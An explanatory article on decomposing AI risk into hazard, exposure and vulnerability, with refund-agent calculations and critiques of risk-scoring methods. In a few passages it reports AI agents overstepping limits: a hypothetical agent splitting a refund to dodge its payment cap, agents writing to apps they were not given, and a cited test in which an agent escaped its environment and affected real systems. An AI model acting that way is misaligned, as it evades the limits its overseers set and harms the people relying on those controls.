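# Splitting AI risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability: estimating the factors, measuring reliability and setting safety targets

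## What hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean, and how they came to be applied to AI

Risk analysis is the study of what could go wrong with a system or an activity, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Disaster planners and safety engineers often split a risk into three factors. The hazard is the source of danger, the exposure is what lies within its reach, and the vulnerability is how easily the hazard harms what it reaches. The split comes from work on earthquakes, floods and volcanoes. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the hazard may be a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, a software agent that deletes the wrong files or a self-driving car that misreads a junction.

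Many safety standards start from something simpler. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international standards on product safety, risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI by combining the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse with the potential severity of their outcomes. The usual shorthand is

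Risk = probability × severity.

By this measure, a huge volcanic eruption that almost never happens can carry less risk than a moderate one that happens every few decades. Such a total may be enough for ranking dangers, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about them.

### Three places to intervene

*Risk Decomposition*, a set of study questions on AI safety, uses the example of an icy road. In the two-factor version, the risk is the probability of a crash multiplied by its severity. The worked answers then name a remedy for each of three factors: gritting the road lowers the hazard, driving only when the journey is essential lowers the exposure, and wearing a seatbelt lowers the vulnerability. The two-factor version treats both gritting the road and cancelling the journey as changes to the probability of a crash, although the highway authority is responsible for the first and the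 driver for the second. Separating the factors leaves the total risk the same, but it shows drivers that they can still reduce their risk on an ungritted road by avoiding inessential journeys and wearing a seatbelt.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. The paper calls a hazard inherent if it is part of the system itself, like the toxic substances in a chemical plant, and systemic if it arises from the surrounding organisation, for instance from a poor safety culture. A hazard with intent, such as a hacker looking for a weak point, is a threat. For an AI system, the hazard is usually a kind of harmful behaviour or failure, and the hazard rate is how often it occurs per request, mile or hour of use.

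Exposure covers which people or assets a hazard can reach and how much use takes place. For a flood, a planner can count the houses on the flood plain. For AI, the amount of use matters as well as the number of people, because a chatbot could mislead someone each time they use it. Vulnerability is how likely a hazardous event is to harm the people or assets it reaches, and how much. For example, a wrong drug dose from a chatbot may kill a patient who doesn't notice the error, but does little harm to a pharmacist who does.

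*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the AI literature often uses "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although the fields the terms came from distinguish between them. For example, a model's tendency to invent drug doses is a hazard. The risk is the harm that tendency is likely to cause over a period such as a year, which depends on how many people ask about doses and how many of them check the answer.

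### From volcanoes to the climate

The disaster researchers who first used the three factors also used "vulnerability" inconsistently. In July 1979 the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought specialists in earthquakes, floods, building and insurance to Geneva for four days. Their report, published by UNDRO as *Natural disasters and vulnerability analysis* (1980), begins its discussion of terms with two conflicting uses of the word. UNDRO's earlier studies had used it for the whole disaster risk. Fournier d'Albe, a UNESCO earthquake specialist, used it for the share of a thing's value that a given earthquake would destroy, and multiplied hazard, vulnerability and value to get risk.

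The experts settled on something close to the UNESCO usage. They defined natural hazard as the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period, and vulnerability as the degree of loss, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). They called the people, buildings, services and economic activity in the area the "elements at risk", which later writers call exposure. Hazard and vulnerability together give the "specific risk", or expected degree of loss. Multiplying that by the elements at risk gives the risk, in lives, injuries and damage. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 houses of equal value, a 2% yearly chance of a flood, and each house would lose a tenth of its value in a flood. The yearly risk is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1, or the value of two houses.

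Floods come in many sizes, of course, and an annex to the report deals with this. Let x be the magnitude of the event, p(x) the probability density of that magnitude over the period, and α(x) the degree of damage that an event of magnitude x inflicts. The specific risk is then

∫ α(x) p(x) dx,

an average of the damage over all magnitudes, weighted by how likely each one is. Hazard and vulnerability are curves here, and a single number for each is a summary of them. For practical work the annex replaces the damage curve with a few steps, so that a designer only has to add up the entries in a table.

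Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, and where one devastates everything in its path, UNDRO put the vulnerability at 100 per cent, so the only factor left to reduce was the elements at risk. Governments could restrict building near the volcano over the long term, or evacuate people and movable goods when an eruption threatened. Vulnerability to falling ash, however, could be reduced, because a sloping roof is less likely than a flat one to collapse under it, and some crops survive it better than others. The factor worth working on could thus differ between two dangers from the same volcano. UNDRO also described information on vulnerability as scarcer, less reliable and less clearly defined than information on hazards.

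Climate science took up the split a generation later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) says that an explicit framing of this kind emerged in its special report on extreme events and its fifth assessment, and that the sixth added how human responses change each factor. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for the sixth assessment, drops the earlier description of risk as a "product" and describes climate risk as the result of "dynamic interactions" between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Each factor may change over time and carries its own uncertainty, and the note does not require anyone to quantify it.

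Reisinger and colleagues write that more frequent floods do not in themselves mean a higher flood risk, because better defences or fewer houses on the flood plain could reduce the damage. Similarly, a study that finds a model misbehaving more often has measured a hazard but not yet a risk. Reisinger and colleagues also say that the three factors do not generally suit the risks of climate policy itself, such as a subsidy that fails to achieve its aim, because a climatic hazard may play no direct part in them.

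Later United Nations usage added a further element, capacity. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (2025) quotes a definition of disaster from the UN's disaster-reduction body in which hazardous events interact with "conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity". Capacity here means the ability to cope, which includes the resources and skills a community uses to contain harm and recover from it. Some analysts treat it as a separate factor, but more often they count it as part of vulnerability.

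### Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation

AI entered this literature partly through the study of human extinction. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) observed that researchers tended to picture each extinction risk, including misaligned AI, as a single event with a definite path to catastrophe. The paper argued that focusing only on preventing hazards was too narrow, and that researchers should also study weaknesses within human societies.

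*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), an earlier paper by Hendrycks and others, includes the split for machine learning in a footnote. It defines risk as the prevalence of a hazard, times the amount of exposure to it, times its damaging effect. Its example is a wet floor. A fan lowers the risk by drying the floor, and a warning sign lowers it if people heed the sign. Young adults face less risk than the elderly because a fall harms them less.

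Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the idea its best-known form in AI safety:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

They call the equation "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. "Hazard" covers both the severity and the prevalence of the danger. Used this way, the equation is mainly a checklist of things to change. Multiplying real numbers is a separate use with its own conditions. Their examples fit the checklist reading. A company worried about leaks through its suppliers can choose suppliers it trusts more, keep them out of rooms that hold sensitive data, or encrypt the data so stolen copies are unreadable.

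Hendrycks and Mazeika include prevalence in the hazard term, and they also suggest combining different hazards by weighting each by its probability. An analyst calculating risk this way has to decide whether the hazard term or the weight accounts for frequency, or it may be counted twice.

They also offer a longer version, with ability to cope as a divisor:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope.

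A hospital that can return to paper records when its AI system fails copes better than one that cannot, so its risk is lower. Hendrycks and Mazeika add a term for the ability to cope because people who lose control of a powerful AI system may have no way to recover. The ability to cope then falls to zero and the risk grows without limit. They reach the same result for every existential risk, meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, because people cannot recover from permanent harm.

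Dividing by the capacity to recover is a poor way to calculate risk when recovery is impossible. Every such danger gets the same infinite score whatever its probability, so halving the hazard doesn't change the score. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika do value each tenfold cut in the probability of permanent failure. The divisor makes more sense as a reminder to work on recovery too. An analyst who already counts recovery within vulnerability should leave the divisor out, since otherwise the same capacity lowers the risk twice.

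They also use the equation to classify research by the factors it addresses. Alignment research tries to lower the hazard by making AI systems less dangerous in themselves, for example less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Monitoring looks for misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour, which lowers exposure because people can avoid hazards they know about. Robustness research lowers vulnerability by helping systems withstand attackers and unusual situations. Systemic safety deals with the world around the system, including malicious uses of AI and the quality of institutions' judgement, and affects all three factors.

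This mapping treats the AI system as the source of danger under alignment and as the thing in danger under robustness. Robustness lowers the model's own vulnerability to hostile or strange inputs, but disaster researchers usually mean the vulnerability of the people and property that suffer the damage. Someone estimating the harm a chatbot does to its users would therefore record better resistance to attack as a lower hazard rate, because the users are no harder to hurt than before. Monitoring lowers exposure only if somebody acts on its alarms. The mapping helps check that a research programme has not neglected a factor, but it does not settle where a given safeguard belongs in a particular estimate.

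### The argument over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their level of risk. It prohibits some uses, such as social scoring, and places strict requirements on high-risk systems but few on spam filters. It uses the two-factor definition of risk, in almost the same words as Guide 51. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that this definition is "not enough" for assessing and reducing the risks of AI. It illustrates this with three kinds of system in which different factors dominate.

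The main concern with diagnostic systems is the hazard. Software that detects skin cancer may be more accurate than a doctor, but a missed cancer can still kill the patient. With recommender systems, which choose the videos, products and posts that people see online, the main concern is exposure. A poor recommendation rarely does one person much damage, but the most popular platforms use these systems, so worries about privacy, addiction and manipulation apply on a massive scale. Zanotti and colleagues also count people who never use an AI system as exposed, because greenhouse gases from training and running models affect everyone.

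Their remaining case is social robots, which read and imitate emotion and work with older people in care or with autistic children. These robots can cause physical injury, but their usual failure is a social blunder, such as misreading a feeling. Few people are exposed, because the robots mostly operate in small, controlled settings. Zanotti and colleagues worry about the users' vulnerability. A regulator who looked only for dramatic failures, or only for large numbers of exposed people, could overlook these robots.

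The risk from a shopping recommender that exploits its users' weaknesses comes from both exposure and vulnerability. According to the paper, there is no risk unless hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present.

None of this shows that the two-factor definition gives a wrong total. A small harm to each of hundreds of millions of users adds up to a large expected harm under either scheme. Zanotti and colleagues present their analysis as a further step that helps in choosing remedies, not as a rival to the usual definition. They also judged their cases without measuring any factor, so "dominates" means that a factor is the natural one to worry about.

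The argument is strongest for general-purpose systems such as large language models. Nobody can list their uses in advance, and a hazard can't be reduced until someone has specified it. It is still possible to keep such models out of medical diagnosis, release them to a limited number of users first, and prioritize protecting children and older people. Zanotti and colleagues admit that a limited release may miss harms that appear only when a whole society uses the system, and that a larger trial is more dangerous.

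Even these authors do not always draw the boundaries in the same place. They say that limiting where people may use a language model reduces the hazard, as does banning asbestos, but that closing a damaged bridge reduces exposure. All three measures keep people away from the danger. The choice of label is partly a convention, and either label does little harm as long as an analyst uses it consistently and counts each measure once.

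The Act takes more account of vulnerability than its definition of risk suggests. Novelli and Galli judge that, among recent EU initiatives on AI, it seems to take vulnerability most seriously. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) repeats a criticism that the Act, by classifying systems according to their intended use, may decide the outcome before anyone has looked at the circumstances. The paper proposes using four determinants (hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response) to assess the two familiar factors, likelihood and severity. Hazards and preventive responses determine likelihood, while the intensity of the hazard, the nature of what is exposed and the vulnerability of those affected determine severity.

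In the icy road example, though, exposure was part of likelihood, because fewer journeys mean fewer crashes. Both placements are defensible, because "exposure" can mean how much a system is used, which affects how many hazardous events occur, or how many people are within reach of an event, which affects how much harm it does.

Some assessors now ask about vulnerability directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, participants rated vulnerability from 1 (not vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable) across 24 AI risks, for seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy.

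## The risk equation in numbers, and when multiplying is valid

To get an answer in dollars or injuries from the notional equation of Hendrycks and Mazeika, an analyst has to replace each factor with a quantity that has a unit. For AI systems the count usually starts with demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as a customer's request. If h stands for a hazard and c for a class of use, then

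Risk = Σ N(c) × r(h,c) × p(h,c) × L(h,c),

where the sum runs over every hazard and every class. N is the number of demands in the period, r is the hazard rate, p is the probability that a hazardous event does harm, and L is the average loss when it does.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers and can pay refunds. Each month it handles 50,000 requests in which it can move money. In 1 out of 500 of these, it pays the wrong person or the wrong amount. Staff fail to catch 30% of these wrong payments, and each one they miss costs the shop $120.

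| Term | Unit | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| N, demands | requests per month | 50,000 |
| r, hazard rate | wrong payments per request | 0.002 |
| p, probability of harm | uncaught errors per wrong payment | 0.3 |
| L, loss | dollars per uncaught error | 120 |

The agent makes 100 wrong payments a month and staff miss 30, so the shop should expect to lose $3,600 a month. The units are a check on the calculation, because requests cancel with requests and errors with errors, leaving dollars per month.

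N is the exposure, r is the hazard, and p and L together make up the vulnerability. L includes the size of a wrong payment here, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika put severity in the hazard term.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, writes the same chain for a single request as the probability of failure, times the probability of harm given that failure, times the expected severity given both. With those conditions, the equation follows from the rules of probability, so any error must come from the numbers put into it. Srivastava therefore asks for separate evidence on each factor: tests on a realistic mix of requests for the failure rate, tests that start from a failure and check whether the controls prevent harm for the probability of harm, and evidence about consequences for the severity.

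Work on other AI systems uses similar chains. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a 2025 paper on automated driving, multiplies the expected number of triggers by the probability of hazardous behaviour given a trigger. The probability is conditional because a car can fail to detect an object only if one is there. For deliberate misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies attack attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. It adds up the results for every route of attack and subtracts the harm attackers would do without AI. The shop could similarly subtract what human clerks would lose on the same requests. If that were $2,000 a month, the agent would add $1,600 a month to the shop's losses.

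Summing over hazards keeps different kinds of events separate. Companies testing self-driving cars in California report far more disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode, than collisions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against pooling the two without an explicit model of severity. Likewise, if the refund agent sometimes reveals customers' addresses, those leaks need their own hazard rate and their own loss. They can be added to the $3,600 only if the shop is willing to put a dollar value on them. Srivastava would report such harms separately.

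The equation also leaves out harm that involves no failure. An agent that faithfully applies an unfair refund policy harms customers without making an error, which is why Srivastava treats intended behaviour and misuse as separate pathways. Multiplying can also miss failures that occur without the hazard. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted misleading cues in AI agents' surroundings and recorded whether each cue reached the agent. In the "boundary" tests, where the failure is writing to an app that the agent was not given, the cue reached the agent in 59.9% of runs, and the agent failed in 25.3% of those. Multiplying these rates gives a failure in about 15% of all runs. But agents also failed in 4.7% of the runs where the cue never arrived, which brings the total to 17%. A calculation that counted only triggered failures would miss about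 one in nine failures.

### When the factors depend on each other

The $3,600 figure is based on the assumption that staff catch every kind of error equally well. Suppose instead that the shop's requests fall into two classes.

| Class | Requests | Error rate | Wrong payments | Share uncaught | Uncaught errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 45,000 | 0.001 | 45 | 25% | 11.25 | $1,350 |
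| Unusual | 5,000 | 0.011 | 55 | 75% | 41.25 | $4,950 |
| All | 50,000 | 0.002 on average | 100 | 30% on average | 52.5 | $6,300 |

The error rate is still 1 in 500 and the uncaught share is still 30%, averaged over requests. The loss is 75% higher than before because staff miss the largest share of errors on the same requests where the agent errs most often. Unusual requests make up a tenth of the total and more than half of the errors.

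The gap has an exact size. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

mean(r × p) = mean(r) × mean(p) + cov(r, p).

Here that is 0.00105 = 0.0006 + 0.00045. The covariance accounts for $2,700 of the $6,300.

Dependence can also lower the risk. If staff check unusual requests carefully and catch every error in them, but miss a third of the errors in routine requests, the average miss rate over all requests is again 30%. Only 15 errors get through, costing $1,800. Losses of $1,800, $3,600 and $6,300 are therefore all consistent with the same two averages.

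Multiplication still works in the costly case if the shop uses the miss rate for the agent's actual errors. Staff miss 52.5% of the 100 wrong payments, and 100 × 0.525 × $120 is $6,300. The 52.5% is the probability of harm given a failure, as Srivastava's version requires. The shop would get this figure by tracing the agent's actual errors. If it tested staff by planting errors in randomly chosen requests, it would get 30% instead.

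Even the correct overall figure goes out of date when the mix of requests changes. If unusual requests double to 10,000 while the total stays at 50,000, the agent makes 150 wrong payments, staff miss 92.5 of them and the loss rises to $11,100. Someone using the old overall rates would still predict $6,300. Calculating the loss for each class separately avoids this error, and a system this simple doesn't need the Bayesian networks or Monte Carlo simulations that larger models use.

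Ignoring dependence can lead us to rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second refund agent also makes 100 wrong payments a month, and staff miss 40% of them whatever the type of request. This agent costs the shop $4,800. The first agent looks better because the product of averages puts its cost at $3,600, but its actual cost is $6,300.

The argument over such reversals began in counterterrorism. *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, describes the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence as a widely used measure. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms. Barry Ezell, who had defended this kind of analysis, replied that toy examples did not prove the critics' own methods would scale up to real terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011),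 in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right that the formula can't guarantee a correct ranking, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the ranking is wrong in practice. Brown and Cox do add, however, that nobody had shown the formula to do better than chance.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a more moderate position. It accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but judged that multiplying the three is sound for floods and inadequate for terrorism. Flood analysts estimate how often a river reaches a given flow, how high the water stands at that flow, whether the levee holds at that height, and what a flood of that extent destroys. Each estimate is conditional on the one before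 it. The council wrote that even in mature fields like this, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not unusual.

Unlike a flood, a terrorist may look for the weakest target, so the chance of an attack can depend on the target's vulnerability. The council thought analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities for terrorism too, and multiply those. It saw a harder problem in feedback, where a choice that affects one factor also changes the others. Suppose the refund agent's developers halve its error rate to 1 in 1,000. Staff see fewer mistakes, pay less attention and begin to miss 60% of them instead of 30%. The shop still has 50 × 0.6 = 30 uncaught errors a month. The multiplication is correct both before and after the change, but an analyst who changed only the error rate would have predicted a fall to 15.

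Attackers also make the losses depend on the defences. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from an AI agent into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or money within reach. Severity falls as recoverability rises. Recoverability is the probability that someone detects the damage in time multiplied by the probability that they can then repair it. A capable attacker suppresses logs and tries to act faster than the repair team, so recovery becomes less likely in the cases where the damage is greatest. A recovery rate the shop measured on honest mistakes would therefore overstate its recovery from fraud.

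In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) make an independence assumption of their own, that more automation makes a failure more likely to do harm but leaves the failure rate unchanged. They concede that this may not hold if, for example, a company tests a highly automated system more rigorously, or the system handles so many more decisions that it encounters more unusual cases.

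Their main example is Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. Srivastava and Sah set the loss equal to the failure probability × 0.9 × an estimated maximum of $500 million, and conclude that the failure probability was about 0.98 per deployment. This inference is invalid because the equation gives the average loss over many deployments, including those that go well, while $440 million was the loss from one that went badly. A firm with a 1% chance of such a failure could have lost the same amount.

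### How other fields divide a risk

Engineers in other fields use similar factors under different names, and sometimes the same names for different factors.

| Method | How often | Chance of harm | How much harm | Way of combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund-agent equation | demands × hazard rate | probability of harm | loss | multiplication of measured quantities |
| ISO 26262 (cars) | exposure | controllability | severity | lookup table |
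| Failure mode analysis | occurrence | detection | severity | multiplication of scores |
| FAIR (cybersecurity) | threat event frequency | vulnerability | loss magnitude | multiplication of measured quantities |

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Its "exposure" is how often the car is in a situation where a given malfunction would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a wet road. It does not depend on the number of cars on the road. Controllability is how likely the driver or other people are to avert the accident. Engineers look up the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability in a table, which gives a level from A to D or no special requirement. The highest rating on all three gives D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. This is like adding the ratings. Adding makes sense if each step stands for roughly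 a tenfold change, because the ratings then act as logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities.

The table has no rating for how often the malfunction itself occurs. The level determines how rigorously engineers must work to prevent the malfunction, so the method is meant to control the hazard rate. The standard is also better suited to faulty parts than to machine learning. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) explains that ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions, and that carmakers needed a further standard, ISO 21448, for situations in which a system cannot be relied on to do what its designers intended. For example, a camera system may miss a pedestrian even though none of its parts has broken.

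In failure mode and effects analysis, a team examines how each part of a product could fail. In the classic form, the team scores each failure's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores into a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. A high detection score means existing checks will probably miss the fault. In the refund example, detection corresponds to the share of errors that staff fail to catch. The American and German car industries dropped the risk priority number from their joint handbook in 2019 and replaced it with tables of action priorities.

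FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is closest to the refund-agent equation. An analyst estimates how often threat events happen, the probability that one leads to a loss, and the size of the loss. If wrong payments are the threat events, the shop has 100 events a month, a vulnerability of 0.3 and a loss of $120. "Vulnerability" in FAIR is only a probability, whereas in disaster research it includes the amount of damage. FAIR includes exposure in the number of events, so a month with twice the requests looks the same as a month with twice the error rate. The shop would want to know which had happened, because the remedies are different.

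Cybersecurity specialists also use "exposure" and "vulnerability" in another sense. In CyBOK's *Risk Management Governance v1.1.1*, part of a reference work on the field, exposure means the people, devices and databases open to an attacker, and vulnerability means the attributes of these that an attacker could target, such as a hardware flaw or an employee who is easy to deceive. A security team's estimate of "vulnerability" may therefore be a list of weaknesses, which cannot be multiplied in the risk equation.

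### Overlapping factors and risky responses

The IPCC's risk diagram shows hazard, exposure and vulnerability as overlapping shapes, with risk in the middle. In *The ambiguity in IPCC’s risk diagram raises explanatory challenges*, Fuchs, Karagiorgos and colleagues (2024) argue that this overlap does not properly reflect the factors' definitions and may confuse more than it clarifies. They object to the picture, but do not dispute that risk depends on all three factors. The diagram shows that all the factors must be present, but not how the risk changes when one of them doubles. Stating the units removes that ambiguity, though it does not settle which factor each safeguard belongs to.

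Suppose the shop sends all unusual requests to human staff, which reduces the agent's exposure by a tenth. The agent's average error rate also falls by half, to 0.001, and the share of its errors that go uncaught falls from 52.5% to 25%. The agent's expected loss drops from $6,300 to $1,350, a cut of 79%, although the shop must add any losses from its staff's handling of those 5,000 requests. Counting the measure only as a reduction in exposure would leave out most of the benefit.

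Anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika's own example, also acts on more than one factor. It identifies hazards such as new kinds of failure, reduces the operator's exposure to them, and can switch the system to a safe mode. Srivastava likewise notes that a control may limit exposure and severity as well as the chance that a failure does harm. The simplest solution is to calculate the whole risk with and without the safeguard and credit the safeguard with the difference, which is the same whichever factor it is assigned to. This method also avoids overstating the combined effect of several safeguards. If two safeguards each halve the loss on their own and act on separate factors, together they leave a quarter of it, but adding their separate reductions would suggest that they eliminate the risk.

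Combining several effects in one multiplier hides how much each contributes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adjusts the total harm from a model by a single "exposure scalar" that depends on how the developer releases it, with a public online service set to 1. Publishing a model's weights can push the scalar above 1, partly because people can copy the model freely, which raises the number of attempts to cause harm, and partly because they can strip out its safety features, which raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. The scalar is a convenient simplification for comparing forms of release, but it does not help a developer estimate how much a safeguard that users cannot remove would reduce harm.

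Measures against a risk can also create new risks. In one case listed in the National Research Council's table on flood analysis, better protection attracts building to the flood plain, so the damage is greater when a flood does get through. For this reason, some climate researchers count people's responses as a fourth source of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* does this partly so that decision makers can see the trade-offs they are making.

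*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* defines response more narrowly for AI, as existing measures that counteract or mitigate risk. In its example, a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, the responses are governance or deployment measures. Under this definition a response can only reduce risk, so assessors have to count a safeguard's side effects elsewhere in the assessment.

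In a calculation, harms caused by safeguards fit best as new hazards. Suppose the shop adds a second AI model to check payments. The checker catches half of the errors that staff miss, which saves $3,150 a month. It also blocks 1 valid refund in every 1,000 requests, and each blocked refund costs $40 in complaints and lost custom. This new hazard costs $2,000 a month, so the checker saves $1,150 a month before running costs. Multiplying by a fourth factor between 0 and 1 could represent the saving but not the added cost of blocked refunds. The case for a separate response factor is stronger when people use the split as a checklist, because the factor reminds them to ask what their safeguards might make worse.

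### Multiplying scores

Many organisations have no measured rates and multiply scores instead. These scores are usually ordinal, meaning they only give an order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The product therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the categories.

The chip company NVIDIA scores each AI hazard from 1 to 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give the formula as

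Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency scores 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each of the other terms scores 0.5, 1 or 2. A medium-frequency hazard that is permanent, gradual, latent and localized scores 3 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 0.5) = 18.75. A high-frequency hazard with the middle rating on every other term scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16, so it ranks lower. Replacing the scores 0.5, 1 and 2 with 1, 2 and 3 keeps the categories in the same order, but the hazards now score 48 and 64, so their ranking reverses even though neither hazard has changed.

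The scale also compresses large differences. A "high probability" hazard gets four times the frequency score of a "very low probability" one, though the true ratio might be thousands to one. Neither severity term measures how many people are hurt or how badly.

Simkin and colleagues write that the exact figure for a single risk offers little insight, because people perceive risks differently, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more valuable. They do not claim that the scores measure quantities of harm. Comparing relative levels is a reasonable aim for a company that has to compare safety problems with privacy problems, for example, but the relabelling example changes those levels. The framework's sample entry, a disinformation hazard, falls from 49 to 5 after the company blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of use and adds a watermark. No combination of the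 published values multiplies to 49, so the entry is presumably only an illustration. Even with valid scores, a drop of that size would not mean that the controls had removed nine tenths of the harm.

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, attempt something more elaborate. They sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 groups of weaknesses and gave each group a likelihood and an impact from 0 to 5. Their method multiplies the two, scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and puts it through the curve

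U = 1 − exp(−k × likelihood × impact),

with k set to 3. It then adds U to five further ratings, for things like the sensitivity of the setting and the safeguards in place, with weights that total 1. U has a weight of 0.35.

The curve separates the least dangerous combinations most, although Muhammad and colleagues want it to make the most dangerous ones stand out. Raising the unscaled product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. Adding the other five ratings causes a larger problem, because for a general-purpose chatbot they contribute 0.4375 to every score, whatever the weakness. Two groups with a likelihood of 0 therefore score 0.438, against 0.770 for the highest group, discriminatory outcomes. Both groups have incidents on record, and their likelihood is 0 only because there are few reports, but a weakness that could never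 cause harm would also score 0.438. No weakness in this chatbot could reach the "critical" band, which starts at 0.85, because the highest possible score is below 0.79.

The method also reruns the scores with randomly varied inputs and measures how much the scores spread. For discriminatory outcomes the standard deviation is 0.011. It is this small because the inputs vary only within narrow ranges that the researchers chose, such as 10% either side of the original likelihood, so it is a poor measure of how uncertain the harm is.

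Scores can still help a team decide which hazards to examine first, as long as nobody treats their product as an amount of harm. When rates are uncertain, a range in real units is usually more informative than a score. If the shop knows only that its agent makes a wrong payment in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 requests, and that staff miss about half, it can expect to lose between $3,000 and $15,000 a month. For harms with no natural unit, such as damage to a reputation, Srivastava suggests estimating the probability that the harm reaches a stated level. The shop could define that level as a formal investigation by a regulator, and multiply the probability of a wrong payment by the probability that a wrong payment leads to an investigation.

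## Estimating the hazard: how often and how badly an AI system misbehaves

The refund example assumed a known hazard rate of 1 wrong payment in 500 requests. A real shop would have to estimate it. The shop would first list the ways the agent could misbehave, then define each kind of event precisely enough for two people to count it the same way, and then measure how often the events occur and how serious they are.

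### Listing the hazards

A list based on news reports will miss dangers that have not made the news. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise assessments that look only at commonly cited hazards. They adapt a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of a serious accident by tracing the sequences of events that could lead to it. Engineers can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each part fails and combine the figures. A neural network has no such parts, so they divide the AI system into "aspects" instead: its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and the domains it could affect. The assessor traces causal paths from an aspect to the harm it could lead to, and from a harm back to the aspects that would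 make it possible.

The refund agent's affordances include a payment tool and access to customer records. An assessor who starts from the records will soon see that the agent could give one customer's address to another, a risk that someone thinking only about refunds could overlook. The agent's domain knowledge may include the amount above which staff review a payment, and a fraudster could coax that out of it. An assessor can also work backwards from a harm, such as a customer left short of money, and trace it to the refund policy itself.

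Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* sorts failures into four levels. First, a technical component, such as the model or the database it searches, can fail. Second, the operational loop, in which an agent repeatedly observes, plans and acts, can fail even if each output looks plausible. Third, the agent can exceed its authority or violate requirements such as honesty and privacy. Fourth, the network of agents and people around it, or the way an organisation governs them, can let failures spread. The table applies these levels to the refund agent.

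| Level | Possible failure of the refund agent | Rate to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | It finds last year's returns policy and treats it as current | wrong payments per refund request |
| Operational loop | The payment tool is slow to respond, so the agent tries again and pays twice | double payments per payment attempted |
| Agentic conduct | It splits a $900 refund into three payments to stay under its $400 limit | breaches per request above the limit |
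| Network and governance | A second AI model approves the first one's mistakes | errors approved per error checked |

An agent can pass at one level and fail at another. The agent that splits the $900 refund may have run every check in its loop and sent each payment to the right customer. The last row matters for the AI checker the shop considered earlier. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the shop cannot find the chance that the agent and the checker both fail by multiplying their separate failure rates.

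One incident can also involve all four levels. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of security tests in which an AI agent found a way out of its test environment, kept going, affected real systems and exposed weak oversight of the test. Someone deciding what to fix should record four failures, but someone calculating risk should count one event so that the harm isn't counted four times.

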